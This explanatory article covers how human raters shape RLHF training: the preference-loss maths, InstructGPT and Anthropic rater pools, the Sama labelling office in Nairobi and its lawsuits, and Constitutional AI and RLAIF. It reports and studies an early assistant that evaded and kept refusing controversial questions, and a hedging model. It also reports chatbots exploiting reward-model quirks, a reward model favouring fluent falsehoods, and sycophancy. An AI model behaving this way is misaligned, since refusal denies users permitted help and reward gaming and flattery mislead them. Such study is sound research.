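The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. It is 0.5 when the gap is 0, about 0.73 when the gap is 1, and about 0.95 when the gap is 3.

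Training adjusts the scores to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the rater's choice:

loss = −ln P(the answer the rater chose is preferred)

Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a larger correction. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model had given to the option the rater didn't choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

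If 100 raters compare A and B and 73 choose A, the 73 small pushes one way cancel the 27 large pushes the other way, and the gap settles at 1. A gap of 1 therefore means that about 73 per cent of raters would choose A, not that A is better by some fixed amount.

The basic formula assumes that raters hardly ever choose a much worse answer. But people sometimes misclick however obvious the choice is, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time.

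### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements on the flagging and ranking. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

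The researchers wrote instructions that defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers and gave examples, such as not assuming that "the president" means the American one. When unsure, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the model.

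In an anonymous survey published by Ouyang and colleagues, nine of the 19 contractors who replied strongly agreed that their pay was fair, eight agreed and two were neutral. Unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply. Of the respondents, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. The nearest public figure for the hourly rate is $15, from a 2023 NBC News investigation. Techzine's *'OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour'* describes this as the bottom rate for OpenAI's data labellers, and Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* adds that they got no benefits. Geo News profiles one of them, Alexej Savreux, whom the InstructGPT paper thanks by name. These reports do not establish what he earned on InstructGPT, or what colleagues abroad earned.

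Contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed on 77 per cent. The screening apparently did little to raise agreement, though it may have improved judgement on sensitive material, which was its main purpose. The second group had produced no training data but preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

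### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, a developer founded by former OpenAI staff, chose its raters more informally. Its researchers began with experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, about 20 of whom produced 80 per cent of the data. They read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the people who wrote well and raised varied topics, expecting them to be good judges too. These workers and others from Upwork formed a regular group of around 30 (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

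Workers could talk to the model about anything. At each turn they chose the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers gave advice and examples but largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

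Bai and colleagues say they tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage. They raised the piece rate when a slower model made conversations take longer, and paid bonuses to workers who hit technical faults. Workers on Mechanical Turk usually got no extra pay for either. The Upwork freelancers earned an hourly rate. The Mechanical Turk workers, still paid by the task, worked faster and supplied at least 80 per cent of the regular group's comparisons.

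Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, compared with 77 per cent for Reddit summaries. Some of the gap is probably due to the task, since two replies in an open conversation can be good in different ways. Gold questions, which have known answers, were hard to use because every conversation was different. The researchers tried having workers review each other's choices, but workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to rank, so dropping workers with low scores would have removed some of the most useful ones.

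On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. It had learned from many workers, which probably cancelled out some of their individual mistakes, as a majority vote does.

Both companies kept their regular groups of raters small enough for researchers to answer questions in a chat room. OpenAI now has thousands of contractors improving its models and has fired several for using AI to do the work, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A developer that buys human preferences at this scale cannot be sure that a human supplied them. Raters also now see more private material. For InstructGPT, the researchers filtered personal information out of the customer prompts used in training. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents and prompts that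 show people reading ChatGPT conversations that can include sensitive personal details.

### Minority views

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a question about a failing marriage, and 27 prefer a gentle one. The reward model can represent this split accurately, as a gap of 1 between the two answers' scores. Reinforcement learning can then lead the chatbot to give the blunt answer well over 73% of the time, because it rewards high scores and the blunt answer always scores higher.

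The strength of the penalty for drifting, λ, determines how far this goes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the formula for a chatbot trained to its theoretical limit, where a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by e^(1/λ). If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this step, a penalty of 1 makes the odds 2.7 to 1 in favour of the blunt answer. It then gives that answer 73 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. Ouyang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.02, which would make the odds e^50 to 1, a number with 22 digits, so the chatbot would almost never give the gentle answer. Real training stops well short of the limit but pushes in this direction.

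To save money, the InstructGPT researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data often could not show whether raters disagreed. The reward model was trained to treat that contractor's judgment as the answer, even if most other raters would have chosen differently.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers, not "human values" in general. They write that a minority group's views might deserve extra weight when a text affects that group most, and they suggest training models that can represent different groups on request. Later research gives some support to keeping minority views in the data. In one study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, models that kept each annotator's perspective could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

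### Answers that sound good

Raters who cannot easily check an answer have to judge it partly by how it reads. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them that the model had no internet access and often invented web links. The workers still often preferred answers with dead links. Piece rates may have made this worse, since workers who stopped to check a link earned less per hour.

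The reward model picked up the same weakness. In one test, it compared two answers about how American presidential elections work. The first was an admission of not knowing. The second was fluent and detailed but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward model scored the second much higher. It chose correctly on 86 per cent of the test set, and its three most confident mistakes were all of this kind. The researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and it probably differed from anything in the training data, so the example doesn't show how often the weakness mattered.

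Length can have a similar effect. Stiennon and colleagues found that their model had learned to write longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of its advantage over the model trained only on examples. Some of that part of the advantage may be legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

The instructions given to raters affected the style too. InstructGPT sometimes hedged needlessly. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from telling contractors to reward humility. But the training reduced some falsehoods. In tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented details 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3.

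Sharma and colleagues later analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views (summarised in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). Training on such choices rewards a chatbot for agreeing with users, even when they are wrong.

Reinforcement learning can make any of these faults worse, because it trains the chatbot over thousands of answers to produce whatever scores best. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot using scores from the first model and scored its answers with the second as a check. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, which means some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting the first model's peculiarities. The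 check cannot detect a mistake that both halves of the data share, such as a general liking for confident prose. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern in synthetic experiments, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary. The score from the reward model used in training kept rising after the score from a larger, more reliable one had started to fall.

### Tired and distressed raters

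Ordinary tiredness among raters may do less damage than one would expect. Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time when alert, but are so tired that they click at random on a fifth of comparisons. They would then choose A about 68 per cent of the time, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers would shrink from 1 to about 0.8. The model would still rank the answers correctly, and more comparisons would make its estimate steadier.

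Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with disturbing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation and delay practical advice. In one of their illustrations, these raters make a fifth of the comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives the comforting answer a score advantage of about 0.12. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions does not remove this advantage, and reinforcement learning can amplify it.

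This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference raters changed in this way or that such a change entered any model's training data. Their figures are illustrative, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. The arithmetic is sound if the premise is true, but a chatbot's warmth is weak evidence for the premise, since a company may have designed it to be warm.

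The most direct test would follow the same raters over time to see whether they favor comforting answers more as they see more distressing material. Only developers and vendors hold the records needed for this. Outsiders can check whether a model's extra warmth appears mainly in replies to distressed users or in all its replies, though this would not identify the cause. The hypothesis would be much weaker if raters' choices stayed stable during long sessions, after allowing for changes in topic and instructions. Anthropic's red-teaming data would be one place to look, because the researchers warned the red-teaming workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

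### Comparisons and the test for coaching

Comparison work falls short of a coaching role mainly on the first of the four defining questions, whether the person explains errors. A comparison records the rater's choice but not the reason for it. One rater may prefer a recipe because its oven temperature is right and another because it is shorter, but the recorded choice is the same. The reason has to be inferred from thousands of other choices, which is one way a reward model can come to reward length. OpenAI's contractors did tick boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only their rankings. Anthropic's workers could show how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

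Anthropic's regular workers came closer to following one system over time. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the model roughly weekly and gave the workers the new versions. But the researchers often ran several versions at once, so a worker would have had trouble telling whether the previous week's choices had made any difference.

Workers had some influence over standards. At OpenAI they could raise questions about the researchers' rules, and at Anthropic their own ideas of helpfulness went into the data, but no individual worker set a standard that the model had to meet. Workers had little authority to stop or redirect the system. An Anthropic worker's choice determined how one conversation continued, but the researchers made all the decisions about training.

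Late in the project, Anthropic tried something closer to coaching. It let the Upwork freelancers rewrite a reply instead of only choosing one, and recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. A rewrite shows what the person wanted changed, but not why. Fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons from that phase came from rewrites.

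## Labelling offices in Kenya and psychological harm, 2021–2026

From November 2021, OpenAI sent disturbing text in bulk to an office in Nairobi, where employees of the vendor Sama read and labelled it for whole shifts. For most of the contractors who trained InstructGPT, such text was one part of a varied job. Sama's workers had an employer and a monthly salary, unlike workers on Mechanical Turk. Sama had promoted this kind of job for years as a way out of poverty.

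### Sama's promise to raise incomes

Leila Janah founded the company in San Francisco in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. It aimed to hire young people from poor neighbourhoods to do digital work for foreign clients, pay them formal wages and train them for better jobs, an approach that development organisations call impact sourcing. Vota (2026), who once supported the idea, tells this history in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. In 2017, the company said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, and that it wanted workers to move on within two years. It became mainly a for-profit business in 2019.

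Sama also claimed to have lifted more than 60,000 people out of poverty, but some of its evidence was weak. Auditors found in 2016 that only 32 per cent of a sample of former workers had completed the company's follow-up survey. A claim that 85 per cent of former workers had stayed in work or education came from a survey of the same design. If the response rate was the same, only 27 per cent of the sample had reported staying in work or education, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 27 to 95 per cent.

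A randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar gives much better evidence. They studied 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's introductory AI course. Some got the training and a referral to a job at Sama's delivery centre, while others got only the training. Vota reports that people with a referral earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Among women, the difference in earnings was 60 per cent. Those who got only the training had no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years.

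The referral therefore produced the effect, and the course did little on its own. Participants who had worked at the delivery centre and left still reported higher earnings at the end of the study, which suggests that the experience had some value elsewhere. But they were not a random group, and some may have left because they already had a better offer. The trial also took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract. It is good evidence that the office raised workers' incomes while it had work, but it could not show what would happen to them if the office lost that work.

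### The OpenAI contract

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers did the labelling in three teams, one for each subject. These details come from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

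Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also received a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. This came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The senior workers who checked the labels could take home up to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work.

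Sama disputed much of this account:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. It said the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, equipment, benefits and team leaders' salaries. This is a fair point about the gap between the two rates, but it does not show how much of the gap was profit. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

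Whether the pay was low depends on which minimum wage it is compared with, because Kenya has more than one. Atkin and Schoar put pay at the delivery centre at about $301 a month, roughly two and a half times the formal minimum they used. But the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than OpenAI's junior labellers took home, although this compares pay after tax with a minimum that normally applies before tax.

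Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months ahead of schedule, after beginning a pilot project in February 2022 to collect sexual and violent images for the company. A billing document shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images, some of them in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in the child sexual abuse category, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it had not opened the images. After the cancellation, most of the text labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller said that managers told staff they wanted to protect them from such content, and that the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

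### Why a safety filter needs people to read abusive text

GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words, many from the worst parts of the internet, and it sometimes produced violent or racist remarks. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to remove the offending text by hand. OpenAI instead built a filter, a second model that recognises such text automatically:

1. People read a sample of passages and label each one, for example as sexual violence or as harmless.
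2. The filter learns from these examples to predict the label a person would give to new text.
3. The developer uses the filter to check the chatbot's answers before users see them, and to remove similar passages from the training data of later models.

People have to read the passages and judge what they mean, because a list of banned words would block a rape survivor's account or a question to a doctor and miss a politely worded threat. The filter learns most from borderline cases, but workers who found gaps in the labelling standard had no authority to fill them. In March 2022, a Sama worker had to label a story in which a rape victim later appears to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, but the document that records her question contains no reply.

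People also have to measure the filter's mistakes by reading samples of both the text it blocks and the text it approves. Suppose a filter checks a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, it will block 950 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, and let 50 harmful ones through. The developer can make the filter less strict to reduce the false alarms, but it will then miss more harmful answers.

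### Labelling and content moderation

Content moderators also read and watch disturbing material, but they decide whether a post stays on a social network, while a labeller's decision becomes an example used to train a model. Meta first hired Sama's Nairobi office to label data in 2017. In 2019, it also hired the office to remove violent and hateful posts from Facebook in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Africanews (2026).

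The difference between moderating and labelling matters because most of the evidence on trauma comes from moderators, who often see photographs and videos of real events, sometimes from their own countries. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Facebook moderator at Sama, called Wabe in the article, who began to see his friends' faces in the shadows after a few weeks in the job. OpenAI's labellers read text, some of it fiction. Text may be easier to bear, but one labeller told TIME that he had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

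### Evidence of psychological harm

Clinical assessments filed in the Kenyan court cases are the closest thing to medical evidence. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) describes a 2024 claim of severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators. PTSD is a lasting condition in which people relive a traumatic experience, avoid reminders of it and feel constantly on guard.

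These people were suing for compensation, so they are not a random sample of moderators, and their symptoms help their case. But selection may explain less than one would expect. About 200 people lost their jobs when Sama left moderation in 2023, and 185 moderators joined the case that followed. If the 140 are among those 185, they make up about three-quarters of the group, a very high rate even if everyone else in it were well.

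The cause is harder to establish because the claim has no comparison group and no measurements from before the moderators took the job. Some moderators came from countries at war, and all of those in the dismissal case had lost their income. Either experience could produce some of the same symptoms. Assessments by clinicians chosen by neither side would help with the diagnosis, but they could not separate the possible causes.

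Interviews provide the most direct evidence on labelling for AI. All four OpenAI labellers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Their accounts show that reading text for a filter can seriously distress some people within a few months. They cannot show how common the harm was, because the four were only about a ninth of the people on the project and spoke to a journalist voluntarily and anonymously.

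Academic studies cover a wider range of jobs. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on moderators, annotators and red-teamers that documents burnout, changes in people's beliefs, PTSD and secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Surveys and interviews can find problems that a company has missed, but they are a poor way to estimate how common those problems are. A survey of current staff can understate the harm because it leaves out everyone who quit because of distress, or overstate it if the workers who are suffering most are the keenest to answer. If workers who see more violent material report more symptoms, the survey cannot show how they felt before they started.

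A stronger study could have compared employees at Sama's office who labelled ordinary images for carmakers with those who read about torture, since the company had recruited both groups in the same city. Researchers could have measured both groups before they started and again several months later. The existing evidence justifies treating the labelling of disturbing material as a psychological hazard, but it does not show how many labellers become ill or whether text does as much damage as video.

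### Which protections work

Qian and colleagues list several techniques researchers have developed to make disturbing material easier to view: turning images grey, blurring them, hiding faces and muting videos. After a shift, workers can write about what they saw, do mindfulness exercises or play Tetris, which may disrupt visual flashbacks. Employers can also provide resilience training and trauma therapy.

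Qian and colleagues describe the training, therapy and workplace programmes as effective, but say that companies have designed them mostly for their own staff and that crowdworkers rarely have access to them. There is less evidence on warnings. Prolific, for example, lets researchers flag sensitive content, but Qian and colleagues say it is unclear how researchers use such tools, whether the tools help workers, and how they affect data quality.

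Measures designed for images, such as blurring, also do little for text labellers. A moderator can often recognise a blurred photograph as violent, but a labeller has to read the words. Sama's text labellers needed other protections, which Sama and OpenAI both say existed. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama limited exposure, offered individual counselling and let workers refuse tasks without penalty.

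The Sama case does not show whether a limit on exposure works, because the two sides disagree about how much workers read. A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has about two minutes for each one, while a worker who reads 70 has nearly eight. Reading fewer passages would reduce exposure, but at the slower pace workers could also spend longer thinking about each one.

Workers were entitled to counselling, but the four whom Perrigo interviewed said that sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. If an hour with a counsellor puts a labeller behind on a target linked to pay, the labeller has a reason not to go. Sama still described on-site counselling by licensed practitioners as one of its benefits when it announced layoffs in 2026, according to TechTrends' *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). This shows that counselling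 was available, but not whether workers used it or recovered.

The bonus for explicit content made up nearly 30 per cent of a junior labeller's pay before commission. A worker who used the right to refuse and asked to move to another project would probably have lost the bonus, as most of the team did when the contract ended. That right is much more useful to workers when the other work available pays the same.

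Workers also need to know what a job involves before they can refuse it. TIME reported in 2022 that Sama had recruited some moderators from other African countries for what they believed were call-centre jobs. They learned what the work was after signing a contract and moving to Nairobi, when leaving would have been expensive. An Ethiopian moderator told DW's *Kenya* that the job meant seeing, with "no warning", dismembered bodies and people being burnt alive.

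### How task designers decide what to disclose

On open platforms, whether workers are warned about sensitive content depends on whoever writes the task. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people from universities and companies who had designed tasks with such content. In a scenario they combined from several known cases, a worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide hotline. The worker finishes the task, cannot sleep for days, and later tells the designer that they would not have accepted it if there had been a warning.

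Task designers had no shared standard for preventing harm to workers. They relied on their own sense of what would upset someone when planning a task, and some described the risks much more fully than others when writing it. They often learned that a task had caused harm only from indirect signs after the work was complete. Their organisations encouraged them to behave ethically but rarely held them to account. Many also thought that telling workers about risks could reduce data quality.

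The designers' concern about quality is reasonable. If a warning about racist language puts off the people the language targets, the remaining raters may flag less of it. But without a warning, those workers still have to choose between finishing the task and giving up the pay. Higher pay and a larger pool of raters might solve part of the problem.

The study shows how designers think about warnings, but it does not show whether warnings protect workers. Qian and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, publications and referrals, and designers willing to discuss the risks of their own tasks are probably more careful than most. A platform could test warnings by randomly giving some workers a detailed warning and others a general one, then comparing how many declined the task, how distressed the rest felt a week later and how accurate their labels were. Anthropic warned its red-teamers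 and invited them to switch tasks, but it did not run such a comparison.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African, brought the first case in May 2022, suing Sama and Meta over pay, trauma and alleged union-busting. He had led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. According to TIME, Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

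In January 2023, Sama said it would give up its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook and cut about 200 jobs. A larger case followed in March, when 43 moderators sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, for unfair dismissal, according to Reuters' *Kenya* (2023). They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, another vendor, not to hire anyone from Sama. In May, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union.

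Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators and that Kenya's employment court had no power over a company based abroad. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case. In September 2024 Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the moderators, announced that 185 moderators would go to trial after Meta lost an appeal, according to the case file kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies. However, a judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court.

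These rulings settled where the moderators could sue but left the merits of their claims undecided. When Sama announced its redundancies in April 2026, HapaKenya (2026) expected the lawsuits to continue, with claims of more than $1.6 billion. A separate group of 30 former moderators is seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each if shared equally (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

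Another Kenyan case against Meta affects where companies may want to put labelling offices, although it is not about workers' conditions. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal organisation, the Katiba Institute, allege that Facebook's algorithms spread incitement during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians is the son of a professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan. The High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi, run by Sama, when they filed it. Hiring a vendor in Nairobi had therefore exposed Meta to Kenyan lawsuits about more than the treatment of the vendor's workers. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

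### From redundancies to liquidation in 2026

After leaving moderation, Sama kept labelling AI data for Meta, the American broadcaster WHIO reported. Some of the data was recordings from Meta's smart glasses. According to the AI Incident Database, reports emerged in February 2026 that workers had seen bank cards, nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, sometimes filmed without the subject's knowledge. Sama had said in 2023 that it would focus on labelling images and video instead of sensitive content, but the new work also involved sensitive content.

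Meta paused the project and then ended it, saying that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama tried to keep the contract but failed. On 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta project, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks says the workers had six days' notice.

On 9 November, TIME drew on a letter from Sama to its creditors to report that the company was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A week later, the Oversight Lab, an organisation that works on the accountability of technology companies in Africa, called for compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

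### Did the lawsuits or the loss of Meta destroy the jobs?

Sama's own explanation for its liquidation supports the case against the lawsuits. Four years of litigation are expensive, and claims of this size can frighten off clients and lenders even if the company expects to win. Sama had already lost business because of bad publicity. Four of its workers said managers had told them Sama dropped OpenAI because of TIME's 2022 article on Facebook moderation, and a Lufthansa subsidiary also ended its contract after the article. Meta had another reason to leave Kenya, because the country's courts had accepted cases against it. Gathimba writes that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side.

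The timing points more towards dependence on Meta, at least for the 1,108 jobs. Sama and Meta had been in court since 2022, yet the Meta project still employed more than 1,000 people in 2026. Sama cut the jobs when Meta ended the project, soon after the reports about the smart glasses, and its redundancy notice cited the loss of the contract. Sama had other clients, including General Motors and Ford, but they did not provide enough work to keep these people on. Appen similarly lost much of its business when Google left.

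Legal bills and the loss of Meta's work probably both contributed to the liquidation, since each would have made the other harder for Sama to withstand. Sama's accounts would help to separate the two by showing how much it spent on lawyers and how much income it lost from Meta. Its letter to creditors is weaker evidence because the company has a reason to blame the people suing it.

Even if the lawsuits did contribute, that doesn't mean the workers were wrong to sue. If the moderators' claims are true, the work made people ill, neither company had compensated them, and without a lawsuit they and their families would have continued to bear the consequences. A vendor that could survive only by leaving them uncompensated was charging too little for its service. People who had only labelled images still suffered a real loss, and a court award to former moderators would not help them.

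Vota argues that neither the Rockefeller Foundation nor the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, accounted for the risk that a client would leave. The trial found gains for people who got a job at Sama, and former employees seemed to do well when they left one at a time, but nobody measured what happened when 1,108 people with similar skills started looking for work in Nairobi in the same month. Donors could require vendors to limit their reliance on any one client, or require clients to give several months' notice and pay into a severance fund. Either requirement would raise the price of the work, and some clients would take it elsewhere.

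Sama's liquidation also makes the dispute over Meta's responsibility more important. The moderators must now compete with other creditors for whatever Sama has left, so even winning their whole case against it may bring them little money. Their best chance of substantial compensation is a ruling that Meta is liable for how they were treated, although Meta says it never employed them.

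## AI systems take over part of the rating, 2022–2026

Anthropic's crowdworkers accidentally taught its first assistant to be evasive. They tended to reward replies that avoided the subject of a harmful request, so the assistant often refused controversial questions and could keep refusing for the rest of a conversation. Anthropic would have needed new instructions and a large new set of comparisons to correct this with raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead wrote down how they wanted the assistant to behave and had a model make the comparisons.

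### How a model replaces a rater

The researchers wrote 16 short principles about harm for each stage of the training and called them a constitution. One tells the model to prefer the reply that a wise, courteous and ethical person would be more likely to give. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Rewriting.** An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a provocative request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and writes a better version. It does this four times for each request, and a language model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
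2. **Comparison.** That model writes two new answers to a provocative request. A separate feedback model reads both, together with a principle, and picks A or B as in a multiple-choice test.
3. **Training.** The researchers use these choices to train a reward model and then the chatbot, as in ordinary RLHF.

A crowdworker's click records only A or B. The feedback model gives each option a probability, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the reward model can learn from both:

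loss = −0.7 ln P(A preferred) − 0.3 ln P(B preferred)

This loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 0.7 chance, which means the two scores differ by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Human raters could supply the same information only if many of them judged the same pair, but OpenAI usually paid for only one judgment per pair.

The probabilities are useful only if they reflect a suitable degree of uncertainty. When the researchers had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 every time, and a chatbot trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. They fixed this by keeping every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so no label called for a score gap of more than about 0.41.

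People still did much of the work. The reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to evaluate the finished models.

The evaluators rated the new chatbot as more harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite fair to the human raters, because the evaluators were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless, while the workers who had produced the older training data were not. The experiment shows that a model can apply a written standard well, but not that it does so better than people who have read the standard.

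### AI feedback compared with human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reported a more direct comparison at Google. The researchers trained one version of a small model with human labels and another with labels from a much larger model, then asked people to judge the answers. The baseline was the same small model before any reinforcement learning.

| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
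|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators who compared the two trained models directly had no clear preference on summaries or helpfulness. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The labelling model's choice could depend on which answer came first. To correct for this bias, Lee and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities. For example, an answer that got 0.8 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second ended up with 0.65.

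The human labels came from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, so the large gap on harmlessness may partly reflect the instructions those workers had. The two methods can also have similar averages but produce different mistakes. An evaluator who doesn't notice fluent falsehoods will miss them from either method.

AI labels cost far less than human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. In a synthetic example, models write the conversation and both answers, then choose between the answers. On the helpfulness task, $300 buys 230 human-labelled examples or about 29,000 synthetic ones.

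At every budget tested for both kinds of data, up to $1,000, synthetic data did as well as human data or better. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then progress stalled. One model got worse with more data. Its win rate against reference answers fell from 88 to 79 per cent, and its share of unfinished answers rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

Results from human data improved more slowly but for longer. At $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models tested, but they never did so on summaries. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one. Among the human data, comparisons by annotators with explicit guidelines gave the best results on helpfulness, while training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models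 worse.

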